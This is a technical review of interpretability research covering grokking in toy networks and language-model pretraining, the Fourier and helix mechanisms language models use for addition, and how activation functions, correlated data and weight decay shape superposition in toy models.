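Manir and Rupa first estimated that a one-layer transformer took 2.18 times as long to grok as the network without attention. The ratio fell to 1.11 after they corrected the training settings, then rose to 1.90 when they gave each architecture the weight decay that had worked best for it in a short screening. This last change came entirely from the network without attention becoming faster, while the transformer's mean delay stayed at 50,800 steps. That doesn't fit their explanation, which is that the transformer's earlier decay was poorly chosen. With five seeds and a standard deviation of 38,745 steps for the transformer, even the direction of the difference is uncertain. The two architectures also used different optimizers throughout.

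Manir and Rupa found that a few frequencies dominated the embeddings of all three trained networks they examined, as in earlier work on modular addition. The five strongest frequencies held 98.5% of the embeddings' energy in the transformer and about 75% in both the GELU and ReLU networks. By this measure, the finished GELU and ReLU networks were nearly the same, although the ReLU network had taken about three times as long to grok.

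### Weight decay and chance at 12,000 parameters

In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer on addition modulo 10, using 80 of the 100 possible pairs. The model had 11,856 parameters, which made it small enough to retrain hundreds of times. Ootani counted a run as successful if the model answered at least 70% of the unseen pairs correctly.

| Weight decay | Share of seeds that succeeded |
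|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.01 | 27% |
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 1.0 | 0% |

Manir and Rupa found the same rise and collapse in a different architecture. Even the runs without weight decay sometimes succeeded, so an experimenter with a single seed could have seen either success or failure at three of the four settings. These successes are weak examples of grokking, though, because in the runs at a decay of 0.1, training accuracy was only briefly ahead of accuracy on unseen pairs. The sweep therefore mainly measures whether the network generalizes.

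Ootani also repeated 300 runs with identical data and starting weights but a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and hence the rounding. The outcome changed in 49 runs, about equally often in each direction, so the overall success rate stayed nearly the same. Moving from a CPU to a GPU changed 19 of 100 outcomes. Ootani had at first mistaken such single-run differences for real effects of the hardware, but runs with more seeds disproved this.

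### Frozen inputs

Freezing the input vectors during training prevented grokking in one study, but networks with frozen inputs still grokked in another. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, gave each number a random embedding, concatenated the two embeddings and passed them to a ReLU network. The network grokked when training could adjust the embeddings, but not when they were frozen. Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, trained networks on frozen one-hot vectors, and they grokked with both ReLU and squaring activations.

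With one-hot vectors, the first weight matrix acts as a trainable embedding and can give each number any vector. Frozen random embeddings do not allow this if they have fewer entries than there are numbers. Longer frozen embeddings may still make a useful arrangement harder to reach, because that arrangement can require large weights. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the two experiments also differ in other ways, including the loss.

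Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, restricted the inputs more deliberately. They trained networks to work out which permutation of five objects results from performing two permutations in a row. There are 120 such permutations, so each one-hot vector has 120 entries. Before training, they used the mathematics of symmetry groups to calculate which 16-dimensional part of this 120-dimensional space a network needs. (For modular addition, the same calculation gives the cosine and sine of a single frequency.) Ordinary networks grokked after a median of 64,050 steps. Confining the embeddings and output weights to the calculated subspace reduced the median to 150 steps, and the networks generalized before they had fitted the training data.

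They also did the opposite and gave a network only whether each permutation is even or odd. The network can then work out whether the result is even or odd, but 60 permutations fit each answer, so it can be right on at most one pair in 60, however long it trains. In unrestricted networks, the share of the embeddings' squared norm inside the right kind of subspace rose from about 13% at the start of training to a median of about 90% at the end. For this family of tasks, much of the delay therefore seems to be the time a network needs to find the right features. The choice of inputs in a toy study can lengthen that search, shorten it or make it impossible for the network to succeed.

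### A repulsion rule and its vanishing signature

Tian (2025), in *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, offers a theory of how this search proceeds in a network with one hidden layer,

Ŷ = σ(XW)V

where X contains one-hot inputs, W the hidden weights and V the output weights. Training lowers the squared error.

At first the hidden features are random and only the output layer V learns anything useful. With enough neurons, V can fit the training data from these random features, which is the memorizing stage. The hidden layer learns from the remaining error, so it would have nothing to learn from if V fit the data perfectly. Weight decay prevents that perfect fit. When decay is weak, the signal that reaches the hidden layer is proportional to the decay strength λ and still contains information about the correct answers.

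Each hidden neuron then changes its weights w to increase

E(w) = ½‖Ỹᵀσ(Xw)‖²

where Ỹ contains the correct answers, centred so that each column averages zero. E is large when the neuron's activation differs strongly between answers. For squaring and an odd modulus, Tian proved that every local maximum of E is a single frequency. Tian's theory also leaves room for grokking without weight decay, because the hidden layer can learn early on, while V is still fitting the data, if the learning rate is high or the output weights start small.

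In the last stage the neurons affect one another. Let F̃ contain their centred activations on all training examples. The signal to one neuron includes a multiple of every other neuron's activations, with coefficients from the matrix B = (F̃ᵀF̃ + λI)⁻¹. For two neurons whose activation vectors have length 1 and overlap s, the coefficient between them is

b₁₂ = −s / ((1 + λ)² − s²)

If the two neurons are similar, s is positive and b₁₂ is negative, so some of each neuron's pattern is subtracted from the other's signal. With more neurons, the same rule applies to the similarity between two neurons that the rest of the neurons can't account for. Tian calls this the repulsion of similar features.

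Xu tested the rule on addition modulo 71 with 2,048 neurons. With squaring as the activation function, the sign of the coefficient agreed with the rule in 86.5% of the 200 most similar pairs of neurons at epoch 50 and 98.5% at epoch 300. With ReLU, agreement reached 100% by epoch 500, though Xu checked only one seed. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule follows from the algebra of inverting a matrix and has to hold for any activation function. The disagreements presumably come from approximations or rounding in the calculation. With squaring, the 200 pairs also became more similar despite the repulsion, and their median similarity rose from 0.20 to 0.64.

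Xu then looked for a sign of this stage to monitor during training. The method takes the last 20 updates to the hidden weights, finds their main directions, and divides the strength of the second direction by that of the third. With squaring, this ratio rose to about 300, compared with 1.3 in networks trained without weight decay, which never generalized. A detector based on the ratio fired in all 15 runs with weight decay and in none of the 15 without. With ReLU, it fired in none of 15 runs, although these networks also grokked and followed the repulsion rule. Their updates had one dominant direction instead of two.

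Someone who expected the detector to work on ReLU networks as it does on squared networks would wrongly conclude that the last stage had not happened. Xu relates the difference to another of Tian's theorems, which applies to training data in which every pair has the same answer. On such data, a squaring neuron memorizes only the most frequent pair, while a ReLU neuron spreads over many pairs. It is not yet known whether this explains the updates of networks that have already generalized.

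Even with squaring, the detector fired about 35 epochs after accuracy on unseen pairs had reached 99%, so it does not give an early warning. Its output also depends on the number of updates it uses. With 5 instead of 20, it fired in all three tested runs that never generalized.

### The learning rule and the size of the circuit

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rule, which they define as the method that computes each neuron's learning signal plus the optimizer that turns that signal into weight changes. On addition modulo 31, networks trained with some rules memorized the training data but did not generalize within the 15,000 epochs allowed. These rules included feedback alignment, which sends errors backwards through fixed random weights, and sign-SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

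All the rules that grokked produced the same Fourier-based algorithm, but spread it over different numbers of neurons. The authors measured this with an effective count,

N = (Σaⱼ)² / Σaⱼ²

where aⱼ is the norm of the weights leading out of neuron j. If k neurons have equal norms and the rest have none, N is k. A layer of 256 neurons had an effective count of about 154 when the authors trained it with Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight. When they rescaled the gradients so that every neuron received an equally strong signal, the count rose to 254. Accuracy on unseen pairs fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

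The cause was that the reference networks added the weight decay term to the gradient before Adam processed it. Decay therefore dominated the updates to neurons with weak gradients, and their weights shrank. Rescaling only the decay term for each neuron had the same effect as rescaling the gradients. The number of neurons in the original circuit thus reflected the optimizer as much as the task.

Sager and colleagues checked this in a language model with 30 million parameters. With the older form of decay, which is added to the gradient, 24% of its MLP neurons were nearly unused. Balancing the decay for each neuron reduced the share to 1.3%. The share was 0.9% with AdamW, a common optimizer for language models that applies decay separately. The effect therefore occurs in a language model, though a very small one. This suggests that small circuits found in toy networks trained with the older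 form of decay are a poor guide to circuit size in models trained with AdamW.

### Do language models grok during pretraining?

The toy networks in these experiments see the same few thousand examples repeatedly, while an LLM sees most of its pretraining text about once and has less opportunity to memorize it before generalizing. Even on modular addition, the delay between memorization and generalization becomes unreliable as the modulus grows. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used measured speeds of memorization and generalization to predict that no model size would grok consistently above a modulus of about 168. The experiments found five exceptions, but at moduli 193, 197 and 199 no tested size showed a delay with all ten seeds. Long training also doesn't guarantee generalization. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), a transformer learned addition and subtraction with about 98% accuracy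 but never solved the withheld problems combining 5 and 7, even after extended training.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in ten checkpoints of OLMoE, an openly released model with 7 billion parameters. They counted a training text as memorized once the model's loss on it became low and stayed low. To measure generalization, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions and tested it on benchmark questions about mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge. They report "local" grokking, in which the loss on a group of texts levels off and performance on related questions jumps later. The delay was longer for texts that the model learned later. They found no single moment when the whole model began to generalize.

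The way the groups were formed weakens this result. The study sorted benchmark questions by the checkpoint from which the model answered them correctly, so a group's accuracy had to rise at that checkpoint. It then matched the groups to training texts with similar content, but this similarity does not show that learning those texts led to the later improvement. A low loss on a text also does not prove memorization, because a model that sees each text about once can have a low loss on many texts before training on them. A firmer finding is that OLMoE's routing, the choice of small MLPs for each token, kept changing after the loss had levelled off, and the routes for different texts became more alike.

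Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, criticize Li and colleagues for fine-tuning the checkpoints and lacking an equivalent of a held-out set. They trained their own models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, for 2,000 steps on web text. They then tested whether a model gives, for instance, "this sketch" a higher probability than "this sketches" in an otherwise identical sentence. An example counted as exposed if either version of its key phrase occurred word for word in the training text, and as unexposed otherwise.

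In five grammatical constructions, the models first reached 80% accuracy on the exposed examples, and usually reached it on the unexposed ones 100 to 900 steps later. Randomly dividing the examples into groups of the same size seldom produced such a lag. During the lag, the models also became much better at predicting the unexposed phrases, and in a few attention heads the word that had to agree attended more strongly to the word it depended on.

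The delay is real, but memorization may not be the cause. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text tend to consist of common words, which a model learns earlier anyway, and random divisions do not control for that. A phrase also counted as exposed even if it first appeared in training after the model had reached 80%. The five constructions come from a benchmark of 67. The selection excluded those that the models learned too early or too late to show a transition, as well as one that showed no lag.

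At best, the evidence confirms an altered form of grokking in pretraining, with a shorter delay that affects different skills at different times. Neither language model study varied weight decay or activation function, or changed depth separately from model size, so the effects of these choices on any such delay remain untested.

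## Do language models add numbers the way toy networks do?

Toy networks that learn modular addition arrange the numbers on circles. Several studies since 2024 have found that language models represent a number partly by its remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, and each remainder corresponds to a position on a circle. The circles have no obvious use in language models, which mostly process ordinary addition, where sums never wrap around. Researchers agree less about how the models combine two such representations into a sum.

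### Approximate size and exact remainders

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, on sums of two numbers up to 260. The fine-tuned model answered 99.7% of unseen sums correctly. To see how each layer affected the scores of possible answers, they applied the unembedding matrix to that layer's output. For 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, while most MLP layers gave higher scores to numbers near 108, the correct answer.

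A layer's scores for all possible answers form a curve, which Fourier analysis splits into waves. A slow wave can only raise the scores of a whole region of the number line, but a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd. Zhou and colleagues removed either the slow waves or the fast waves (periods of about 10 or less) and measured the model's accuracy.

| Waves removed | From MLP layers | From attention layers | From both |
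|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

Removing slow waves from the MLP layers typically made the model miss by 10, 50 or 100, while removing fast waves from the attention layers made it miss by less than 6. Zhou and colleagues concluded that MLP layers mainly supply the approximate size of the answer and attention layers its remainders. These roles overlap, since removing the fast waves from both kinds of layer did far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

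Without fine-tuning, GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar periods when the prompt contained four worked examples. Most of their errors were multiples of 10, as were all the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Outsiders cannot see the activations of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the errors are only indirect evidence that these two models use the same mechanism.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied three models without fine-tuning. GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B had to add two numbers from 0 to 99, and got 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the sums right. The authors described the activations at the token for a number a with nine quantities:

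helix(a) = C · (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

The entry a places the numbers along a line, and each period T adds a circle. A line and one circle together form a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. C is a matrix that regression fits to the residual stream.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, the researchers ran the model on a sum such as 20 + 59 and replaced the activations for 20 with the point for 36 on the fitted helix. They then measured the rise in the logit of 95, the answer to 36 + 59. The table gives the average rise over 100 pairs of sums, at the layer where each replacement worked best.

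| Replacement | Rise in the logit |
|---|---|
| The real activations for the new number | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The real activations, reduced to their main directions | 6.13 |
| Polynomial | 3.09 |

The circles alone had 82% of the effect of the real activations, and including the line increased this only slightly. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect. Removing the helix from the activations harmed addition about as much as removing the activations entirely. On some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, the main directions of the activations worked better than the helix, so the activations probably contain information about numbers that the helix doesn't capture.

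Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the circles protect against imprecision. GPT-J's representations of numbers lie very close to a line (R² = 0.997), but adding two positions along that line and choosing the nearest answer gives the right result for fewer than 20% of sums below 100, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

### Why the periods are 2, 5 and 10

In toy networks with one-hot inputs, the frequencies vary from seed to seed, but training on text favours particular periods. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined. The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people write round numbers more often. A peak therefore does not prove that a model has learned anything about remainders.

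Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of text. They then tested how well a linear probe could read a number's last digit from its embedding, with 0 meaning no better than guessing and 100 meaning perfect. A transformer scored 85, while an LSTM, an older type of network, scored close to 0 even though its peak at period 10 was larger than the transformer's.

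They also proved that such a mismatch is possible. Suppose a number with last digit r and m tens has the embedding Ar + Bm. The strength of the signal at period 10 depends only on A. As B grows, numbers with different last digits become more interleaved, until a linear probe can identify the last digit little better than chance.

What the transformer learned depended on the text around the numbers. When Fu and colleagues replaced every number with one drawn at random according to its overall frequency, the peaks remained but the probe score fell to chance. When they kept the number sequences intact but moved them into other texts, the score was 29. The score also depended on the optimizer. It was 85 with Muon, a recent optimizer, and 72 with AdamW. The codes for remainders emerged gradually during pretraining, unlike in grokking.

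The way a tokenizer splits numbers can also produce these codes, as Fu and colleagues showed by training transformers on addition alone. Their tokenizer cuts long numbers into blocks of three digits, so each block of the answer is

c = (a + b + carry) mod 1000

Long numbers are split into blocks of digits, one per token, so ordinary addition becomes modular addition within each block. Models trained on sums of up to nine digits learned nearly perfect codes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10, whichever optimizer they used. When every number fit into one token, so that sums did not wrap around, the embeddings varied with the seed and optimizer, and probes for the remainders stayed near chance. Models that added in base 15 learned remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead.

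This fits an earlier result from Zhou and colleagues. They trained GPT-2-XL from scratch on their single-token sums, and it reached 94.4% accuracy without any visible periodic features. GPT-2-small, with 124 million parameters, reached only 54% from scratch, but it reached 100% with all five seeds when they gave it frozen number embeddings from a pretrained model.

The modular addition task correctly predicted circles in GPT-J. A small transformer trained on ordinary addition, with one token per number, would have led a researcher to expect none, even though its task looks closer to GPT-J's. Periodic number codes are confirmed in LLMs, but their periods come from decimal notation and its use in text, whereas those in the toy networks come from chance.

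### From two helices to one

Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that GPT-J adds in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position in the prompt. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 turn these into a helix for a + b, and later MLPs convert that helix into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, replacing the activations at the last position with the nine-number helix for a + b worked better than replacing them with a 27-dimensional summary of the real activations.

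For 36 + 59, adding the angles on each circle gives the following result.

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 360° = 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540° − 360° = 180° | last digit 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The circle with period 100 would be enough to distinguish the numbers below 100 if the model could represent angles exactly. But neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart on it, so a small error would turn 95 into 94 or 96. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle with period 10 and opposite each other on the one with period 2. The line can help rule out 195, which is at the same point as 95 on all three circles.

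Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm. Their interventions show that GPT-J uses a helix for the sum, but the Pizza algorithm also ends with the answers on a circle, so this result doesn't establish which algorithm GPT-J uses. Unlike the Pizza, the Clock multiplies the sines and cosines of the two angles. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the MLPs do this multiplication, but they could not isolate the step and write that they do not know how the model builds the helix. The helix for a + b also fit Llama 3.1 8B's activations less well than GPT-J's. They tentatively attribute this to Llama's gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies two quantities, and think Llama probably uses a modified algorithm.

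Kantamneni and Tegmark give attention a smaller role than Zhou and colleagues do. The method may explain part of this. Kantamneni and Tegmark found five late attention heads in GPT-J that pass on a sum that earlier MLPs computed. If GPT-2-XL has similar heads, filtering their output would make attention appear to compute remainders that it only passes on.

### Digits and carries

When GPT-J answered with a wrong number, it was 10 too low in 46% of cases and 10 too high in 28%. Answers that were 10 too low were not significantly more common when the last digits added up to more than 10, as they would be if GPT-J were forgetting to carry. Kantamneni and Tegmark instead suspect the final step. For 36 + 59, the answers 85 and 105 fit the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 just as well as 95 does.

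The helix represents a number as a whole, but Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, found that models also process its digits separately. They looked for MLP neurons whose activations depend on the units, tens or hundreds digits. In one example, a model was computing 347 + 231. When they replaced the activations of its units neurons with those from 261 + 512 = 773, its answer changed from 578 to 573.

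Such replacements gave exactly the intended answer in 33% to 69% of additions in Llama 3 8B, depending on the digit, and in 15% to 34% in Llama 3 70B. Both models read a three-digit number as a single token, so their tokenizer does not force this separation of digits. Gemma 2 9B, which reads one digit at a time, also showed it.

The main experiments used only sums without carries. A model that computed each digit independently would get 85 instead of 95 for 36 + 59, because 6 + 9 would give 5 and 3 + 5 would give 8. Baeumel and colleagues conclude from a supplementary test on Llama 3 8B that sums with carries use the same mechanisms, but some part of the model still has to add the missing 10.

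Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku suggests how a model could add without an explicit carry. As Baeumel and colleagues summarize it, one pathway estimates the size of the answer and another determines its last digit. For 36 + 59, if the estimate narrows the answer to between 90 and 99, a last digit of 5 leaves only 95. The estimate uses the full numbers, so it includes the carry automatically. Zhou and colleagues' slow and fast waves have much the same two roles.

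Addition is harder when a model writes a long answer in several tokens, because it writes the highest digits first, and each may depend on a carry from digits it has not yet written. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) visualizes LLM activations and shows that they form a cluster for each output digit, subdivided by the incoming carry. The activations therefore contain information about the carry, but a visualization cannot show how the model uses it.

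Formatting can make a network represent carries more explicitly. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a small transformer that learned multiplication with a space before each digit of the answer. At each space, the network represented the carry into the next digit. According to the paper, this result is consistent with studies that found no carry algorithm in LLMs, because training on ordinary text did not require those models to learn one.

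### Many narrow rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, and concluded that these models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single algorithm. In this account, each important neuron responds to a simple pattern in the numbers and slightly raises the scores of the answers that fit it. For 36 + 59, one neuron might respond because 36 is even and another because the answer lies between 90 and 100. The model answers 95 because the combined effect of many such neurons gives 95 the highest score.

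In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to preserve most of the model's arithmetic ability. A program matched 91% of these neurons to predefined types of rules. Silencing all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on problems where the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

On problems the model answered incorrectly, the matching neurons together gave the correct answer slightly less support than on problems it answered correctly. The incorrectly answered problems had more matching neurons, contrary to the initial guess that the model fails when too few rules apply to a problem.

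Nikankin and colleagues consider periodic features only part of the mechanism, but their account overlaps with the periodic one. A neuron that responds to even numbers, for example, has period 2. Even in toy networks, the algorithm is visible only in the summed contributions of many neurons, so rule-like neurons are compatible with an algorithm. The accounts differ on whether the contributions fit together systematically. If the periodic account is right, neurons with the same period should form a group whose combined output indicates the sum's position on the circle for that period.

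### Months, hours and gated neurons

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues found such groups in Llama 3.1 8B (*Arithmetic in the Wild*, 2026). They also used questions that are closer to the toy task than ordinary sums are, such as which month comes six months after August. Llama's activations for month names lie on a circle, so the model could in principle answer by moving six steps around it, as a toy network with modulus 12 might.

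When a question about months requires adding 6 and 8, Llama first computes 14 and then converts it to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by copying part of the model's activations from a question about months into an ordinary sum. In more than 60% of cases, Llama then answered with the expected total, such as 14, or with that total plus 100. It never answered with a month. Even when Llama had answered the question about months incorrectly, the copied activations produced the correct total 63% of the time, which suggests that converting the total to a month often caused the error.

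The authors traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of that MLP. Silencing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while silencing all the other neurons in the same MLP reduced it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses the same groups to add months, weekdays and hours. For 18 + 4, the neuron outputs within each group that the authors plotted add up to an arrow pointing to 22 on the circle for that group's period. At least in this layer, the addition mechanism is more organized than an unordered collection of rules.

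These neurons belong to a gated MLP, which computes

MLP(h) = W_down(SiLU(W_gate h) ⊙ W_up h)

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry. A neuron can therefore take one number through W_gate and the other through W_up, and multiply the results. About 17 of the 28 neurons do this in questions about months, weekdays and hours. In one of them, the W_gate input responds to starting hours that are multiples of 5, and the W_up input responds when the number of hours to add is one more than a multiple of 5.

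The Clock needs products of this kind, so gated MLPs could bring Llama's method closer to the Clock than GPT-J's is. Kantamneni and Tegmark, however, suggested that gated MLPs are why Llama fits their account less well. Nobody has yet shown that Llama's neurons carry out the Clock's trigonometry. In ordinary sums, all 28 neurons respond to both numbers through both of their inputs, which makes the calculation harder to separate into steps.

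The evidence supports only a modified version of the toy algorithm in Llama. Llama combines two numbers separately on several circles, with many neurons contributing to each result. But it uses decimal periods even for months, where a toy network would use circles that fit the modulus of 12. It then needs another step to turn the total into a month. Feucht and colleagues did not examine how that step works, and they studied the 28 neurons in only one model. The multiplication of sines and cosines that defines the Clock remains untested in LLMs.

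## How do correlated data and weight decay change the way features are packed together?

A language model represents many properties of a text, called features, such as whether it is in French or mentions a dog. A model probably has far more features than dimensions, so some of the directions that represent them have to overlap, which is called superposition. Reading one feature then also picks up part of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, which is called interference.

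Much of the thinking about superposition comes from the toy model in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022). Its features were independent and rarely active, and interference was noise that the network had to suppress. Later researchers trained the same network on lists of which words occur in passages of real text and found that interference could also help.

### The 2022 model

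Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. One matrix W compresses the input to m numbers, fewer than n, and its transpose expands them again:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The column W_i is the direction that represents feature i, and b is a list of adjustable constants, the biases. Training lowers the squared error

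L = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

averaged over many inputs, where the researcher chooses the importance I_i of each feature.

How a network with two dimensions stores five features depends on their sparsity. If all features are always active, the network gives the two most important ones a dimension each and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stores four features as two antipodal pairs, meaning the two features in each pair point in opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as a pentagon.

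### Two features in one dimension

The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, which has two features, each either 0 or 1, and a network with one dimension. Let W = (1, −1), so that h = x₁ − x₂, and let the biases be zero.

| Input | h | Before the ReLU | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
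| (0, 1) | −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The output is wrong only when both features are active. If each is active 5% of the time, independently of the other, this happens in 0.25% of inputs. The squared error on each of these inputs is 2, so the average error is 0.005. A network that stored only the first feature and always guessed 0 for the second would have ten times the average error, 0.05. Sharing produces a larger error than storing only one feature once each feature is active more than half the time.

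The ReLU is essential here because it turns the −1 in the second and third rows into the correct answer, 0. A linear readout of h can explain at most half of either feature's variance, however rare the features are. With the ReLU, the readout explains about 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time.

### From pairs to pentagons

The same reasoning explains the larger shapes. If only feature i is active, with value 1, and all features are equally important, the error is

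(1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{j≠i} ReLU(W_j·W_i + b_j)²

The first term is small if the network reproduces the active feature, and the sum measures false signals on the inactive ones. A negative overlap W_j·W_i adds nothing to the sum because the ReLU removes negative values, and a negative bias can also cancel a small positive overlap. For sparse data, the case with one active feature matters most. With five features at 90% sparsity, exactly one is active in 33% of inputs, and two or more are active in only 8%.

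Training therefore tends to spread the feature directions so that few of them have a positive overlap. In a pentagon of vectors of length 1, each feature overlaps by 0.31 with its two neighbours and by −0.81 with the other two. The network can cancel the effect of the 0.31 overlap by lengthening all five vectors and lowering the biases. With a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, it outputs 1 for an active feature of value 1 and 0 for its neighbours. But it outputs only 0.28 for a feature of value 0.5, so trained networks end up with a weaker bias and some interference.

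Elhage and colleagues measured how much of a dimension each feature gets:

D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i·W_j)²

Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. D_i is 1 for a feature with its own dimension, 1/2 in an antipodal pair, 2/3 in a triangle and 2/5 in a pentagon. When Elhage and colleagues compressed 400 equally important features into 30 dimensions, the values clustered at fractions like these. The average stayed near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsities because the network kept using antipodal pairs. They found some of this "too elegant to be true" and suspected it was partly a peculiarity of their model.

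### Other activation functions and losses

Without the ReLU, negative overlaps between features increase the loss as much as positive ones, and a network with m dimensions never stores more than m features. It learns the principal components of the data, the directions along which the inputs vary most. With independent features of unequal importance, these are the m most important features.

*The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models* (Lad and Kostolansky, 2023) tested five replacements for the ReLU. With tanh, the network behaved almost as if it had no activation function. This makes sense because tanh leaves negative values negative, so they still count as errors on inactive features. GELU and SiLU, which are common in language models, still produced antipodal pairs, but features shared dimensions less. The plateau at half a dimension per feature appeared only with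 ReLU, so it looks like an artifact of the activation function. Lad and Kostolansky suggest that ReLU's sharp corner may be responsible.

They also report that networks with a sigmoid output packed nearly 20 features into each dimension. The experiment had 200 features and 20 dimensions, so the true average can't exceed 10. Like the 2022 study, they estimated the number of stored features from the sum of the squared weights. A sigmoid needs large inputs to produce values near 0 or 1, so large weights probably inflated the estimate.

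A forum post, *Minor interpretability exploration 2 extending superposition*, extended the comparison to 26 activation functions. The amount of superposition varied greatly while the error varied little, and functions with non-negative, asymmetric outputs generally produced more superposition. The post is a small exploration, and its remarks on GELU contradict each other. If very different arrangements do have nearly the same error, it is less surprising that small changes to the setup can alter the geometry.

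The choice of loss also affects how features are packed. Another post, *Alternative models of superposition*, counted only the errors on active features, and the network squeezed dozens of features into two dimensions. Presumably this worked because false signals on inactive features no longer added to the loss. Its authors spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in it. Shi and colleagues describe a more thorough analysis of a model with a quadratic objective, in which the features tend to form one large overlapping block instead of many small polygons and polyhedra.

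### Replacing independent features with words

In real text, many features occur together. For example, a passage that mentions December is more likely than others to mention Christmas. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) kept the 2022 network but changed the data. After removing very common words such as prepositions, they took the 10,000 most frequent words left in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each input represents 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, with a 1 for each of the 10,000 words that occurs there and a 0 for each that doesn't. They still know exactly what the features are, but the correlations now come from real text.

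The network's output for word i is

x′_i = ReLU(‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i·W_j) x_j + b_i)

The sum is the interference. If the features are independent, it contains no information about x_i, and the best the network can do is suppress it. But if word j often appears with word i, a positive overlap between them makes the sum larger in the passages where x_i is likely to be 1.

Suppose two words always occur together and the network has one dimension for them. With W = (0.71, 0.71), each word contributes 0.5 to its own output and 0.5 to the other's, so the network outputs 1 for both. The squared weights add up to 1, compared with 2 if each word had its own dimension.

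The general argument starts from the network without a ReLU. Its best solution makes WᵀW equal to P, the projection onto the m main principal components. (The bias takes care of the average, so x here means the deviation from it.) If the data vary only within those m directions, the projection leaves every input unchanged:

P_ii x_i + Σ_{j≠i} P_ij x_j = x_i

The interference is therefore (1 − P_ii) x_i, the part of x_i that the word's own weights do not supply. In an ideal case with 12 features spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, P_ii is 1/6, so the other features contribute five-sixths of each output.

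The same calculation gives the sum of all squared weights, which is the sum of the diagonal entries P_ii. For a projection onto m dimensions, this sum is m. A network that suppresses interference needs ‖W_i‖² ≈ 1 for every feature it reproduces, or about d in total for d features. Weight decay therefore favours the projection. The difference between the two totals is largest when the bottleneck is tight, with m much smaller than d.

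A few directions capture the variation in real text only approximately. The rest of the variation still causes false signals, but a ReLU with a negative bias can remove many of them. A network can therefore use helpful interference while suppressing harmful interference.

### Clusters, months and the Beatles

In the networks trained on WikiText, words with related meanings formed clusters when the bottleneck had 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker at 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay, as the argument about weights predicts. This evidence consists mainly of two-dimensional maps of the word directions. Three different methods of drawing these maps showed clusters. A word's place in a cluster does not show that the network stores it well, because words with an R² below 0.3 also clustered. (R² is the share of a word's variance that the output explains.)

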